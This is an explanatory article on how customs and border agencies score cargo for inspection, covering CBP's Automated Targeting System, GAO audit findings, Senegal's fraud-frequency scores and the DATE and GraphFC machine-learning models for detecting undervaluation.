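# Risk scoring in border and cargo screening: how automated systems recommend inspections, how they err, and who answers for the result

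## What a border screening system does

A border screening system is software that compares data about a shipment or traveller with written rules or a statistical model, then recommends whether officers should take a closer look. It does this before anyone has seen the goods or met the person. The result is usually a risk score, a number that rises with the warning signs in the data. The agency sets a threshold, and a shipment that reaches it counts as high risk.

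The best-documented example is the Automated Targeting System (ATS), which US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) introduced in 1999 and uses for both cargo and travellers. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. GAO's public reports leave out whatever the government considers sensitive, so the public record shows how a container moves through the system but omits most of the system's rules.

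### From filing to release

At least 24 hours before a container bound for the United States is loaded onto a ship, the ocean carrier must send CBP the cargo manifest, which consists of a bill of lading for each shipment on board. The importer must supply ten more items by the same deadline, including the country of origin. The carrier must also supply two others, a plan showing where each container sits on the ship and messages that report the container's movements and whether it is full or empty. These requirements are commonly known as the "24-hour rule" and the "10+2 rule", according to GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2012). *CBP Seeks Comment on ANPRM Regarding New Requirements to Provide Greater Visibility* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that on 2 September 2026 CBP published an advance notice of possible new requirements that would give it a clearer view of supply chains.

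ATS merges the filings into one record for each shipment rather than for each container. A large shipment may fill several containers, and several small ones may share one. CBP may examine a whole container because of one shipment in it, so one importer's score can delay another importer who has a clean record.

The software next checks the record against intelligence and law enforcement data and against its rules, adds up the points, and classes the shipment as low, medium or high risk. A possible match with a known terrorist raises the score, as does invalid information. Membership of CBP's trusted-trader programme, whose companies accept security checks in return for fewer examinations, lowers it. The score can change during the voyage and afterwards. Importers also file entry documents, which CBP uses to calculate the duty. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2015) notes that these documents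 can arrive several days after the ship, when the container may already have left the port. They can raise a low score above the threshold or lower a high one below it.

If the furniture scores as high risk, ATS automatically puts it on hold. A targeter, an officer who reviews scored shipments and chooses which to examine, then checks which rules added points and searches public records, government databases and the internet. If the targeter finds, for example, that the shipper merely shares a name with someone on a watch list, they can seek approval for a waiver, a recorded decision not to examine the shipment. Targeters must also review medium-risk shipments, and they can hold any shipment at their discretion.

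Some of this work happens before the ship sails. CBP had arrangements with 61 foreign seaports in September 2024, according to GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2025). Its staff there can ask the host country to scan a suspect container. If the scan suggests a weapon or other contraband and the host declines to open it, CBP can mark the container for examination on arrival or forbid the carrier to load it.

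In Newark, an enforcement team scans the held container with an X-ray or gamma-ray machine and checks the image for anomalies, including dense areas that could be shielding. If the image shows an anomaly, the container goes to an examination station, where officers unload it and search the contents. They seize contraband if they find any and otherwise release the goods. Nearly every container also passes through a radiation detector on its way out of a US port, regardless of its score.

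The team must then record the examination and its result in a module of ATS. The recorded results are the main evidence on whether the scores were right. In its 2015 audit, GAO reviewed 40 shipments that CBP's data listed as high risk but neither examined nor waived. Only two belonged on the list. Officers had examined or waived 12 of the others, but the record was faulty or ATS had failed to link it to the shipment. The remaining 26 had not been high risk when they arrived, or had never come to the United States. GAO did not select the 40 at random, so the proportions cannot be generalized to the whole database. CBP said it was correcting its data.

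### Expert knowledge written as rules

An expert system is a program that stores specialists' knowledge as explicit rules, usually of the form "if this condition holds, draw that conclusion", and applies them to the facts of a case. A classic example is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s. It used several hundred rules taken from doctors to identify bacterial infections and suggest antibiotics.

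The part of ATS that produces the security score is a simple expert system called a weight set, a collection of rules with points attached to each. CBP consults targeters from the ports as subject experts when it revises the rules, and a targeter can see which rules contributed to a given score. The system is simple because its reasoning stops after one step. Each matching rule adds its points and the total is the score, whereas in MYCIN the conclusion of one rule could become the starting point of another. People can read the rules and argue about them, but the system responds only to warning signs that someone has written into the rules.

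### Why agencies do not examine everything

GAO reported in 2015 that about 11.6 million maritime shipments reached the United States each year in fiscal years 2009 to 2013, and that ATS classed less than 1% of them as high risk. That is at most about 320 a day across all US seaports. The share depends on where CBP set the threshold, so it is weak evidence of how dangerous cargo is. Before adopting a new set of weights, CBP estimates how many examinations it would cause.

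On a typical day in fiscal year 2024, CBP processed 88,582 truck, rail and sea containers and 3.8 million low-value shipments, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tariffs, smuggling, and the US-Mexico border wall puts a lot on Customs*. Container imports came to 28.09 million twenty-foot units in 2025, almost exactly the 2024 total, according to Descartes Datamyne's *U.S. Port Data* (2026). A forty-foot container counts as two units, so the number of boxes was smaller. The flow is also uneven. Schuler (2026) reported in *U.S. Container Imports Set to Break Pandemic-Era Record Ahead of Tariff Deadline* that importers hurrying to beat new tariffs had put July 2026 on course for a monthly record.

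The U.S. Code's *Screening and scanning of cargo containers*, which dates from 2006 and took its present form in 2007, imposes three duties. The government must screen every container arriving by sea for signs of high risk. It must scan or search every container it identifies as high risk before the container leaves the port. And no container may enter the country unless it was scanned abroad, with both imaging and radiation equipment, before loading. The deadline for this third duty was July 2012, but the Secretary of Homeland Security may postpone it by two years at a time by certifying that at least two of six conditions exist, including that scanners raise too many false alarms and that using them would significantly slow trade.

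The Secretary postponed the requirement to scan all inbound containers in 2012, again in 2014, when he called full compliance "highly improbable, hugely expensive", and a third time in 2016. FreightWaves' *U.S. lawmakers say with new technology, it’s time to inspect all inbound* covers that year's arguments. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that equipping foreign ports would cost $22 billion. Todd Owen, then head of CBP's field operations, said that every X-ray machine he had seen still needed an operator to find the anomalies, and that CBP was scanning 3.7% of roughly 11 million containers a year. Janice Hahn, who represented the district that includes the Port of Long Beach, replied that suitable technology existed, and that vendors would not invest in better machines while the department kept dismissing the idea. CBP did scan every container from Port Qasim in Pakistan, but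 the port sent only 65,000 in 2015.

The requirement was still in the code in 2025, and scanning is still selective. The acting head of the same CBP office told Congress that most of the agency's large scanners examine traffic that officers have targeted or referred, and that ATS picks out high-risk shipments before they arrive (Sabatino, 2026, *Smarter Borders, Safer Nation*).

The U.S. government is moving closer to universal scanning at land borders. The *Securing America's Ports Act* (2021) ordered a plan for scanning all vehicles and freight trains there. CBP estimated that it would need 434 large scanners to do this by 2027. When GAO reviewed the plan, CBP had yet to buy 281 of them.

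Even if every container were scanned, a person or program would still have to judge each image and choose which containers to unload, based on the image as well as the paperwork. CBP intends to use AI to reduce the manual work of reading images, which partly answers Owen's objection.

### Different aims, different scores

The figure of under 1% comes from a score for national security alone. CBP also looks for drugs, unpaid duty, banned or unsafe goods and people who are not allowed to enter, and a score that works for one of these may be useless for another. This is partly because the base rate, the share of all shipments or travellers that actually involve a violation, differs between them, and partly because the consequences of a mistake differ.

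Weapons of mass destruction are the extreme case. GAO wrote in 2012 that there had been no known incident of a cargo container being used to transport one. CBP officials thought an attempt was unlikely but potentially catastrophic. An agency in this position will accept many examinations that find nothing, and it has no past finds from which to learn what a shipment carrying such a weapon looks like.

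Officers regularly find drugs, but only in a small share of the vehicles and containers they scan. According to Sabatino, CBP's large scanners made over 17 million scans in fiscal year 2025, which led to the seizure of 110,000 pounds of narcotics. Even if every seizure had weighed only a pound, fewer than one scan in 150 would have led to a seizure, and loads can be far heavier. A single truck in Texas in November 2025 was carrying nearly 2,000 pounds.

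Schuler (2026) reported in *One in Ten Inspected Cargo Units Found With Safety Deficiencies* that more than one in ten cargo units that government authorities inspected in 2025 had safety deficiencies, pointing to problems in how shippers declare, pack and secure containers. This is a hit rate, the share of examined units with a violation. If inspectors chose units they already suspected, the rate among all cargo is lower.

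Unpaid duty costs the state money, some of which it can recover later by auditing the importer. CBP was collecting nearly $600 million a day in duties and taxes in fiscal year 2025, up from $241 million in 2024, and higher duties make a false declaration more profitable. On an average day, CBP also turns away nearly 1,200 of the more than one million travellers who arrive, or roughly one in a thousand. A mistaken flag in traveller screening affects a person rather than a shipment.

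Totals that combine different screening aims don't help much in judging a risk score. Mondaq's *Keeping the Chain Secure* cites a GAO count of about 215,000 cargo security incidents in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, but that count includes both drug cases and trademark violations.

### Green, yellow and red

Many customs services turn the result of screening into a colour. Goods in the green channel leave without any check. In the yellow channel an officer examines the documents, such as the invoice and the certificate of origin, and may ask the importer for more. The red channel means a physical examination of the goods, usually along with the papers. Some countries add a blue channel, which releases the goods at once and passes the file to auditors. (The red and green exits at airports look similar but work differently, since there the travellers choose for themselves.)

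CBP's low, medium and high classes resemble the three main colours, except that a yellow result typically involves the importer. When ATS gives a medium score, a targeter must review the data, but the importer may never hear about it.

### Two ways to be wrong

A score can flag a shipment that contains no violation, which is a false alarm, or pass one that does, which is a miss. Much of the burden of a false alarm falls on the importer, who faces delay, storage charges and often the bill for moving and unloading the container. The agency also loses officers' time that it could have spent on another shipment. The time lost depends on the type of examination, since a scan may take minutes while unloading a full container requires a crew. The harm from a miss depends on what the screening is meant to catch, and ranges from a small loss of revenue to a disaster.

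Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. When a violation is very rare, most flags are false alarms even if the score is good, because wrongly flagging a small share of the many innocent shipments produces more flags than the few real violations do.

False alarms are also easier to notice than misses. Officers discover a false alarm when they open the container and find nothing illicit. They learn of a miss only through other means, such as a tip-off, a later investigation or a random inspection. An agency's records therefore contain many of its false alarms and few of its misses. Officers may also overlook what is hidden in a container that the score rightly flagged, and the record will then show a false alarm.

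### Recommendation and decision

Officially, the score is a recommendation, and an officer decides whether to inspect. Targeters at all six units GAO visited for its 2012 report described the score as a starting point and said they ultimately based their decisions on further research. Some feared that more automation would waste their knowledge of the cargo at their own ports.

ATS automatically places a hold on a high-risk shipment, and the container waits until a person acts. CBP's rules require targeters to review only medium- and high-risk shipments, so a container with a low score can travel from a port in Asia to a warehouse in New Jersey without any targeter reading its record. In that case, the software's recommendation not to inspect the container serves in practice as the decision.

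## Writing the rules and adding up the score

A low score can determine what happens to a container, so the rules the agency writes and the points it assigns to them matter a great deal. CBP doesn't publish the rules or the points for its maritime national security weight set, but GAO's audits mention a few of the rules in general terms.

### The data behind the score

The manifest was originally the main input. *Presentation of Vessel Cargo Declaration to Customs* (2002), the regulation behind the 24-hour rule, first required carriers to submit it to the U.S. Customs Service, CBP's predecessor, before loading. The carrier must give the full name and address, or an identification number, of the shipper and of the consignee, who receives the goods. Vague descriptions such as "freight of all kinds" are not acceptable, according to the text reproduced by the shipping insurer Steamship Mutual.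 Even so, terrorism experts, traders and some of CBP's own inspectors told GAO for a 2004 report that the manifest was among the least reliable or useful sources for targeting.

In 2006 Congress ordered the collection of more data, and the 10+2 rule followed in January 2009. Seven of the importer's ten items identify companies or people: the seller, the buyer, the importer of record, the consignee, the manufacturer, the party that will first receive the goods, and whoever loaded the container. Two identify places, the country of origin and where the container was packed. The last is the tariff number, a code for the type of goods.

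GAO's summaries give a single deadline of 24 hours before loading for all ten importer data items, but the Code of Federal Regulations requires the importer to supply the packing location and the packer's identity only "as early as possible". The carrier must send the stowage plan within 48 hours after the ship leaves its last foreign port, and each container status message within 24 hours after recording it. A score calculated before loading may therefore be based on incomplete data.

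GAO found in 2017 that by 2015 importers were filing for about 99% of shipments bound for the United States. Filings can still be wrong, partly because importers depend on suppliers for much of the information. One company told GAO that it had stationed 23 people abroad to teach its vendors the requirements. Until December 2016, CBP's system accepted filings with a missing or invalid country of origin, even though the score uses it. Such filings were a very small share of the total.

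Some containers don't appear on any manifest. CBP finds them by comparing the manifests with the stowage plans, and in 12 weeks of 2010 it identified 1,050 that were carrying cargo.

### What the rules look for

GAO distinguishes between tactical and strategic rules. A tactical rule responds to specific intelligence and usually looks for particular entries in the data, such as a certain name. CBP can generally change tactical rules fast enough to react to a warning. A strategic rule covers a more general threat, or a relationship between several pieces of data in one record or across many. CBP tests strategic rules repeatedly before using them to check that they have the intended effect.

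The weight set contains both types. Its rules look for possible terrorist matches, past violations of US law by a party to the shipment, and incomplete records, such as those missing required addresses. The score also depends on the country. In 2008 CBP analysts ranked countries by terrorism risk and separately by narcotics risk, then turned the rankings into scores. CBP added the terrorism scores to ATS that year and the narcotics scores in 2009.

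CBP draws its rules from officers' experience, trends in suspicious activity, law enforcement cases and raw intelligence, according to DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017). The same document states that ATS scores cargo and vehicles but not travellers. If a traveller's details match a rule, an officer reviews the match. People named in cargo records are a partial exception, since their past violations can count towards the shipment's score.

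For cargo, the formula is:

Risk score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here w is the number of points a rule carries, and x is 1 if the rule's condition is met and 0 otherwise. ATS recalculates the sum whenever someone adds or corrects data.

### An invented example

The rules, points and thresholds below are made up for illustration and do not come from CBP. A score of 30 or more is medium risk, and 60 or more is high.

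| Invented rule | Points | Address left out | Address supplied | New watch-list entry | Membership confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A party may match a watch-list entry | +50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| A party has broken customs law before | +25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| A required address is missing | +20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The country of origin does not fit the manufacturer's address | +15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
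| The importer is in the trusted-trader programme | −20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| **Score** | | **45** | **25** | **75** | **55** |
| **Class** | | **Medium** | **Low** | **High** | **Medium** |

A customs broker files the data for a shipment of office chairs. The importer has one old violation, worth 25 points, and the broker forgets to enter the importer's address, which adds 20. The shipment scores 45 instead of 25. This makes it medium risk, so a targeter must review it. GAO describes a similar case, in which a targeter traces a medium score to a clerical error and decides that no examination is necessary.

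Here the mistake takes up some of an officer's time. The effect would have been worse if the country of origin had also not matched the manufacturer's address. The mistake would then have raised the shipment's score from 40 to 60, enough for a hold. A single error can also trigger two rules, for instance if a garbled address is both incomplete and in the wrong country. It then adds points twice, as if it were two separate warning signs.

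The last two columns show changes during and after the voyage. First, a name resembling the shipper's goes onto a watch list, and the score rises to 75. Then the entry documents confirm that the importer belongs to the trusted-trader programme, and the score falls to 55, below the high-risk threshold. CBP has not made public whether its real points would let membership offset a possible terrorist match. The designer of the invented weights could prevent that offset by making a possible match worth at least 80 points.

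### Revising a weight set

CBP can make small changes quickly, such as adding a rule in response to an intelligence report. For a substantial update, it follows five steps, which GAO describes:

1. Identify what the new version needs to do.
2. Design several versions that do it in different ways.
3. Test and evaluate them.
4. Choose one and replace the existing weight set.
5. Monitor how the new version performs.

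CBP consults targeters at a rules conference before updating the rules, and headquarters decides what to do with their suggestions. It may reject a change that would help one port but cause problems at others, or add a rule that affects only one port or region. At the time of GAO's 2012 audit, officials had no set threshold for how much feedback justified an update and used their own judgment.

The update that added the 10+2 data took about two years. CBP held a conference in February 2009, a month after the new filing requirement took effect, and then drafted five versions of the weight set. It focused on two of them because they used the new data and reflected current information about countries of interest. In September 2010 GAO reported that the data were available but that CBP had not yet added them to its targeting criteria. CBP produced a project plan that December and launched the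 new version on 18 January 2011, according to GAO. CBP had estimated the workload from each version but could not show that the one it chose was more accurate than the others.

Record-keeping was another weakness. In January 2010 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that CBP tested new rules on real data but did not document the tests or the resulting changes. The inspector general also wanted CBP to record why it accepted or rejected each proposal. Without these records, a later team cannot tell whether a weight of 20 points reflects evidence, a compromise or a guess. CBP responded by setting up a documentation process.

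GAO reports that a procedure CBP adopted in May 2015 requires managers to compare any proposed version of the weight set with the existing one. They must also review the weight set if it misses its performance target two quarters in a row.

### Four ways to select a declaration

Customs services that mainly look for unpaid duty have a supply of past cases, which the designers of a terrorism score lack. *Inspecting less to inspect better* (Geourjon, Laporte and colleagues, 2012) describes how five West African countries began using theirs. Customs officers in the region were inspecting large numbers of containers and generally finding fraud in less than 3% of them. Two of the paper's four authors worked for the customs service of Senegal, its main case.

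The paper recommends combining four ways of choosing which import declarations to inspect. One is to inspect every declaration involving a trader, type of goods or trade route that is new to the customs database. Customs has no history from which to calculate a score for these, and knowing that new entries are always inspected gives traders a reason to identify themselves correctly.

Customs can also inspect on fixed criteria, such as every declaration above a certain value or every trader that has gone a given number of weeks without an inspection. These criteria can reflect unconfirmed suspicions, so they can cover new kinds of fraud. Geourjon and colleagues warn against having too many, because automatic inspections soon cancel out the benefit of scoring.

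The method centers on a score calculated from past fraud. The paper argues that customs should also select a significant share of declarations at random, so that traders and dishonest officials cannot simply adapt to the statistical criteria. This is especially important at the start, when the records of past fraud are least reliable.

### Calculating a score from past fraud

The calculation begins with a fraud frequency. For an importer, this is:

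Fraud frequency = fraudulent declarations by the importer ÷ all declarations by the importer

Both numbers cover the same period, and the result lies between 0 and 1. The ratio counts only fraud that officers have detected, so it also depends on how often they inspected goods. Statisticians can calculate the same ratio for a type of product, a country of origin or a customs regime (the legal procedure under which the goods enter, such as temporary import).

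The simplest ways to combine these frequencies are to take their average, a weighted average or the highest of them. The choice can change the outcome. Suppose the frequencies are 0.02 for the importer, 0.01 for the product, 0.004 for the country and 0.002 for the regime. The plain average is 0.009. If the importer counts for 40% and the others for 20% each, the average is 0.0112. The highest value is 0.02. Senegal's planned system, SAGAR, used a weighted average with an inspection threshold of 0.01, so this declaration would be inspected under the 40% importer weight but not under equal weights.

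More elaborate systems estimate the weights from past declarations, with this equation:

Pr(Fraudᵢⱼ = 1) = α + β₁fq₁ᵢⱼ + β₂fq₂ᵢⱼ + … + βₙfqₙᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

The left side is the probability that declaration i is fraudulent with respect to product j. Each fq is the fraud frequency for one criterion, and each β is the weight given to that criterion. α is a constant, and ε stands for whatever the criteria do not explain. Once statisticians have estimated α and the βs, they can calculate a new declaration's score from its fraud frequencies. Because the score is a weighted sum, it can fall below 0 or above 1, which is impossible for a probability, but it can still rank declarations by risk.

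The five countries adapted the approach to their own circumstances. Benin used an econometric model of this general type. Mali, whose customs software was hard to modify, used fraud statistics to label traders, products and countries as low, medium or high risk. It then applied written rules, such as sending a declaration to the red channel if two labels were high. In Senegal, about 40% of import transactions involved unregistered traders, whom the database could not tell apart. SAGAR would send all of these transactions for detailed inspection instead of scoring them.

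Geourjon and colleagues tested SAGAR's score on past declarations by registered importers, setting it up with four quarters of data and applying it to the next quarter. For the first quarter of 2011, the score selected about 2,000 declarations for strict inspection, compared with about 5,200 under the existing systems. Its selection included 28 of the 34 cases in which inspections under the existing systems had led to litigation. For the second quarter, it selected about 1,400 declarations instead of 4,900 and included 24 of the 45 litigation cases.

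The share of known cases caught fell from 82% in the first result to 53% in the second, though the paper describes the second as only slightly worse. The hit rate held up, at roughly double that of the existing systems in both quarters. The test left out the other three ways of selecting declarations, which, according to the paper, should recover nearly all the missed cases. It also could not show whether SAGAR would have found fraud that the existing systems had overlooked.

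### Expert weights and statistical weights

Experts can write a rule about something that has never happened, which is why CBP can score cargo for weapons of mass destruction. Where inspection results exist, experts can also learn from them, but that takes good records. GAO reported in 2006 that CBP had no automated way to compare the results of random examinations with those of routine ones, and CBP did not introduce a system for recording examination findings until 2008.

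Statistical weights require such records. Customs needs a database that links each detected violation to the relevant item in the original declaration, and staff who can analyse it. Senegal set up an office with a customs inspector, two statisticians and IT specialists, and had to compile a coherent database before it could begin the analysis. The results of customs inspections were supposed to update the risk profiles in the country's existing scoring system, which the private inspection company COTECNA had built, but Geourjon and colleagues found that this exchange of data did not take place. About 70% of imports bypassed the company's risk analysis.

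An agency can add an expert rule soon after receiving a warning, while a statistical score reacts to a new fraud only after officers have caught and recorded some cases. Statistical scores may adapt faster to gradual changes. SAGAR's designers recalculated its risk profiles every quarter in their tests, whereas CBP took two years to incorporate the 10+2 data. Geourjon and colleagues complain that customs services in developing countries seldom update their written rules, which gives fraudsters time to adjust.

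Targeters can see ATS's record of the rules behind each score, but importers and the public cannot. A fraud frequency, or an average of four, is easy to understand. The βs are harder to explain, because each depends on which other criteria are in the equation. Scores that a computer learns from more complicated patterns can be harder still. Ownership also matters, since Geourjon and colleagues found that customs services had difficulty adapting private inspection companies' systems and seldom used them to choose inspections.

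Anyone who can change an expert rule or its points can favour a trader, and this is difficult to detect if the agency keeps no record of changes. Geourjon and colleagues see the reliance on human judgment as a major shortcoming of traditional selection and argue that statistical scoring reduces it. But officers still produce the violation records that statistical scoring uses. An officer who finds a fraud and does not record it, through carelessness or for a bribe, lowers that importer's recorded fraud frequency and makes future inspections less likely. They accept that early violation data will be "fairly unreliable" for such reasons. Traders also supply much of the data that both types of score use, so neither can be more trustworthy than the traders' declarations.

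## Choosing between written rules and learned models

Senegal's statisticians decided which fraud frequencies to use and how to combine them. With a learned model, a program makes more of these choices by fitting a scoring formula to past declarations and finding the combinations of data that point to fraud. The best-documented customs models detect undervaluation, in which an importer declares too low a price in order to pay less duty.

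### How a learned model scores a declaration

Developers start with old declarations that officers have inspected, each labeled with the recorded finding of fraud or no fraud. They turn every declaration into a list of features, the numbers that the formula will use. Some features, such as the weight, come straight from the form. They calculate others, such as value divided by quantity, which gives the unit price, and tax divided by value, which shows whether the importer is paying unusually little duty. The importer's record can also be a feature, for instance a 1 if the importer's past fraud rate is among the highest tenth and a 0 if not.

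The program adjusts the formula until its scores match the labels as closely as possible, and the developers test it on later declarations that they did not use to fit it. In daily use, the computer scores new declarations and sorts them from highest to lowest score. Officers inspect from the top of the list for as long as time and staff allow.

Many such formulas consist of decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions. In the office chair example, with invented figures, the first question might be whether the chairs cost less than $15 each, and the second whether the importer has filed fewer than ten declarations. Two yeses lead to an endpoint, called a leaf, that adds 1.2 to the score. A low price from an established importer might add only 0.1. An expert could write the same rule, but would have to think of the combination and choose both cut-off points. The program tries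 many combinations and cut-off points and keeps those that best separate fraudulent declarations from honest ones.

In a method called gradient boosting, the program builds trees one after another, fitting each to the errors that the earlier ones left. It adds up their results and converts the total, z, into a probability:

Probability of fraud = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the total starts at −3 and three trees add 1.2, 0.9 and 0.4, then z is −0.5 and the probability is 0.38. Unlike the weighted sum of fraud frequencies, this probability always lies between 0 and 1.

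### How DATE works

The DATE model (Dual Attentive Tree-aware Embedding) came out of a data analysis project launched in 2019 by the World Customs Organization (WCO), the intergovernmental body for customs services. The model's developers worked with the Nigeria Customs Service and published the code. The WCO (2020) compared DATE to the head of a targeting centre who receives reports from 100 analysts. The head pays more attention to the analysts who know the importer and the goods, because averaging the reports would waste information.

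As Kim, Tsai and colleagues (2020), in *DATE*, describe it, the model has three stages:

1. Gradient boosting builds 100 trees, each up to four questions deep. A declaration ends up in one leaf of every tree, so 100 leaves describe it. One leaf might stand for "weight over 100 kg and quantity over five". DATE represents each leaf as a list of 16 numbers, called an embedding, which it adjusts during training. The importer and the tariff code get 16 numbers each as well.
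2. An attention mechanism first compares the leaves with one another, since a low price may mean more when the importer also has a bad record. It then gives each leaf a weight that depends on the importer and the product.
3. From the weighted leaves and the embeddings of the importer and product, DATE calculates two outputs: the probability of fraud and the extra duty that an inspection would bring in.

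The attention weight of leaf i is:

αᵢ = exp(aᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

Here aᵢ measures how relevant the leaf is for this importer and product, and the sum runs over all 100 leaves, so the weights add up to 1. During training, the program reduces the errors in both outputs together:

Total error = fraud error + c × revenue error + penalty for large parameters

Kim and colleagues set c at 10. A larger value makes the model focus more on revenue. An agency can rank declarations by either output, and the choice matters because the most likely frauds are not always the most expensive.

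### What the Nigerian test measured

Nigeria was inspecting nearly all its imports, so its records also included fraud in ordinary-looking declarations. The data covered 1.9 million declarations from 2013 to 2017, each for a single type of goods. Kim and colleagues trained DATE on the first four years and tested it on 276,440 declarations from 2017, of which 2.24% were fraudulent.

| Ranking method | Hit rate, top 1% | Frauds found, top 1% | Extra duty found, top 1% | Frauds found, top 5% | Extra duty found, top 5% |
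|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest declared value | 2.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% | 4.6% | 35.0% |
| Importer's past fraud rate | 11.4% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 14.4% | 13.2% |
| Boosted trees alone | 90.0% | 40.2% | 24.6% | 71.8% | 57.2% |
| DATE, by probability of fraud | 92.7% | 41.3% | 45.0% | 86.5% | 84.4% |
| DATE, by expected extra duty | 82.3% | 36.6% | 49.3% | 86.4% | 84.6% |

When DATE ranked the declarations by probability of fraud, the top 1% (about 2,760) contained about 2,560 of the roughly 6,200 frauds in the test. The boosted trees alone found almost as many. DATE's main advantage was in finding the expensive frauds, which nearly doubled the extra duty. Part of this advantage came from training on both outputs. When the researchers trained the model on fraud labels alone, the share of extra duty in the top 1% fell from 45% to 35%.

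The importer's past fraud rate, the simplest of the fraud frequencies, was a poor predictor by itself. But Kim and colleagues did not compare DATE with expert-written rules, so its advantage over a good weight set is unknown.

The data also had a flaw. For the fraud cases, the researchers used values that officers had corrected after inspection, because a technical fault prevented them from extracting the importers' original values from Nigeria's customs system. DATE may therefore have learned partly to recognise the corrections, which new declarations do not contain.

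Average values and taxes were 66% higher for the fraudulent declarations than for a typical one. The researchers tried to undo the corrections by multiplying these figures by 0.6, or by random numbers around 0.6, and reran the test. The hit rate in the top 1% stayed at 93% to 95%, while the extra duty found in the top 5% fell from 84% to about 77%. These results are only partly reassuring, because multiplying value and tax by the same number leaves the ratio between them unchanged, and that ratio could still reflect the correction.

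One of the paper's examples raises the same doubt. DATE gave a used Toyota a 98% probability of fraud, and the leaves with the most weight pointed to a high value per kilogram and little tax. An undervalued car should have a low declared value per kilogram, so the high figure may be the officers' correction.

A live trial would avoid the problem, because the model would score declarations before anyone corrected them. The team planned one in three stages at the Tin Can and Onne ports, which handled nearly 41% of Nigeria's trade. Researchers would first compare the scores with inspection results, then show officers the scores before they inspected, and finally reduce the number of inspections. The trial began in March 2020. The developers later reported that changes in trade or fraud patterns over time, known as concept drift, could ruin the model's accuracy in live use.

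### Learning from few inspections

The WCO wrote in 2020 that DATE performed noticeably better than other models even at low inspection rates, but that does not mean it performed well. In *GraphFC*, Singh, Tsai and colleagues (2023) hid a growing share of the labels in data from a country that inspected nearly everything. DATE and boosted trees held up reasonably well while at least 30% of the labels remained, but below that their performance dropped sharply. Around 40% of the 90 countries in one comparison physically inspect less than 5% of shipments.

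GraphFC, the model that Singh and colleagues developed in response, also uses uninspected declarations. It arranges all declarations in a network, linking each one to a point for its importer and a point for its tariff code. Two declarations by the same importer are therefore connected even if officers inspected only one. This design needs only two links per declaration, while linking every such pair directly would take far too much computer memory.

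During training, the program first gives connected declarations similar numerical descriptions, which requires no labels. It then learns from the labelled declarations to predict the same two outputs as DATE, using data from each declaration and its neighbours.

The researchers tested GraphFC on data from three unnamed countries, keeping only 5% of the labels. In country B, the hit rate in the top 1% rose from 15% with DATE to 40% with GraphFC. In country C, it rose from 80% to 87%. In country A, both models had a hit rate of only 4.5%, and DATE found slightly more of the fraud. When the researchers left the unlabelled declarations out of GraphFC's training in country B, its hit rate fell to about 25%, so much of the gain came from those declarations.

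Importers without a history may explain some of the difference between countries. About 49% of the importers in country B's data were absent from the training records, compared with 10% in A and 5% in C. Among these new importers, GraphFC's hit rate in country B was 54%, against 7% for DATE. In country A, however, DATE did better with new importers too.

Singh and colleagues chose the 5% of labels at random, which real agencies do not do. Officers inspect what they already suspect, so their records contain a lot of familiar fraud and little of any other kind. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) describes the same problem for insurers, who can establish fraud only in the claims they investigate and have to divide their effort between known types and the search for new ones. Random inspections are one way for customs to look for new types.

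A country with few records might also use knowledge from other countries. *Knowledge Sharing via Domain Adaptation in Customs Fraud Detection*, by Park, Kim and Cha, proposed a shared "memory bank" through which customs services could support one another.

*Pattern Recognition of Scrap Plastic Misclassification in Global Trade Data* (Bin Ramli, 2025) uses public UN trade statistics instead of inspection records. It looks for products whose reported volume rose as their unit price fell, which may mean that traders were passing off contaminated scrap as a more valuable plastic. The model identified high-risk segments of the trade with nearly 94% accuracy. That figure is not comparable with DATE's hit rate, because the UN statistics record totals for whole products and countries, not the results of inspections. The method can help inspectors decide where to look, but they would still have to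 find out which shipments were fraudulent.

### What an agency gains and gives up

Written rules take a lot of upkeep. The WCO's *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Customs* (2025) calls the expert systems of the 1980s "inherently brittle", meaning they worked well only within a narrow field. When the US Internal Revenue Service tried such systems for tax audits, the complexity of the tax code often led to wrong assessments, and human auditors had to step in.

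Staff can refit a learned model to recent inspections without writing new rules, but the model, like Senegal's scores, depends on good records. In the Nigerian test, DATE improved quickly until it had about two years of data and more slowly after that.

A score from a learned model is usually harder to explain than a total from a weight set. The WCO report says deep learning models, which pass data through many layers of calculation, often work as "black boxes". Explanations matter to inspectors, who may have to go through dozens of documents and hundreds of packages in a warehouse while an angry trader waits. Kim and colleagues expected them to resist a model whose choices came without explanation.

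To explain a score, DATE shows the leaves with the highest attention weights. An officer can read these because they resemble written rules, but two leaves out of 100 are only part of the calculation. Other methods estimate how much each feature contributed to a score. *Pattern Recognition of Aluminium Arbitrage in Global Trade Data* (2025) used one with boosted trees and found that unit price and its deviation from the norm mattered most. The paper suggests that customs services should give more weight to price than to volume in their own risk systems. A learned model can thus help experts revise their rules, but a feature's contribution shows only what the model relied on, and the experts must still judge whether it makes sense as a sign of fraud.

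Old inspections also limit what a model can recognise. In the Nigerian test, inspecting DATE's top 5% would have found 90% of the frauds by importers absent from the training data, and 74% of those by the most active importers. The pattern was reversed for tariff codes, with 73% of frauds found for codes absent from the training data and 92% for the most common ones. A product that is new to the country is thus harder to score than a new company, at least where labels are plentiful.

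Screening systems still need written rules to act on new intelligence, because a warning that a certain shipper is moving weapons does not change the score from a model trained on undervaluation.

### What customs services use

Relatively few customs services had fully deployed learned models by 2024. The WCO (2024) surveyed its 186 members between April and June of that year, and 116 answered. Twelve had fully deployed some form of artificial intelligence (AI) or machine learning, 43 were developing or piloting it, and 45 were considering it. These figures cover every use in customs, so fewer services may have used it to score cargo. Ninety-seven administrations reported a need for training in technical skills, the most common training need.

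An earlier figure looks much higher. According to the World Trade Organization (WTO, 2022), more than half of the respondents to a 2021 WCO survey already used AI, machine learning and the internet of things (networked sensors and devices). The two results are hard to compare because "using" a technology can include a small trial and the earlier figure combines several technologies.

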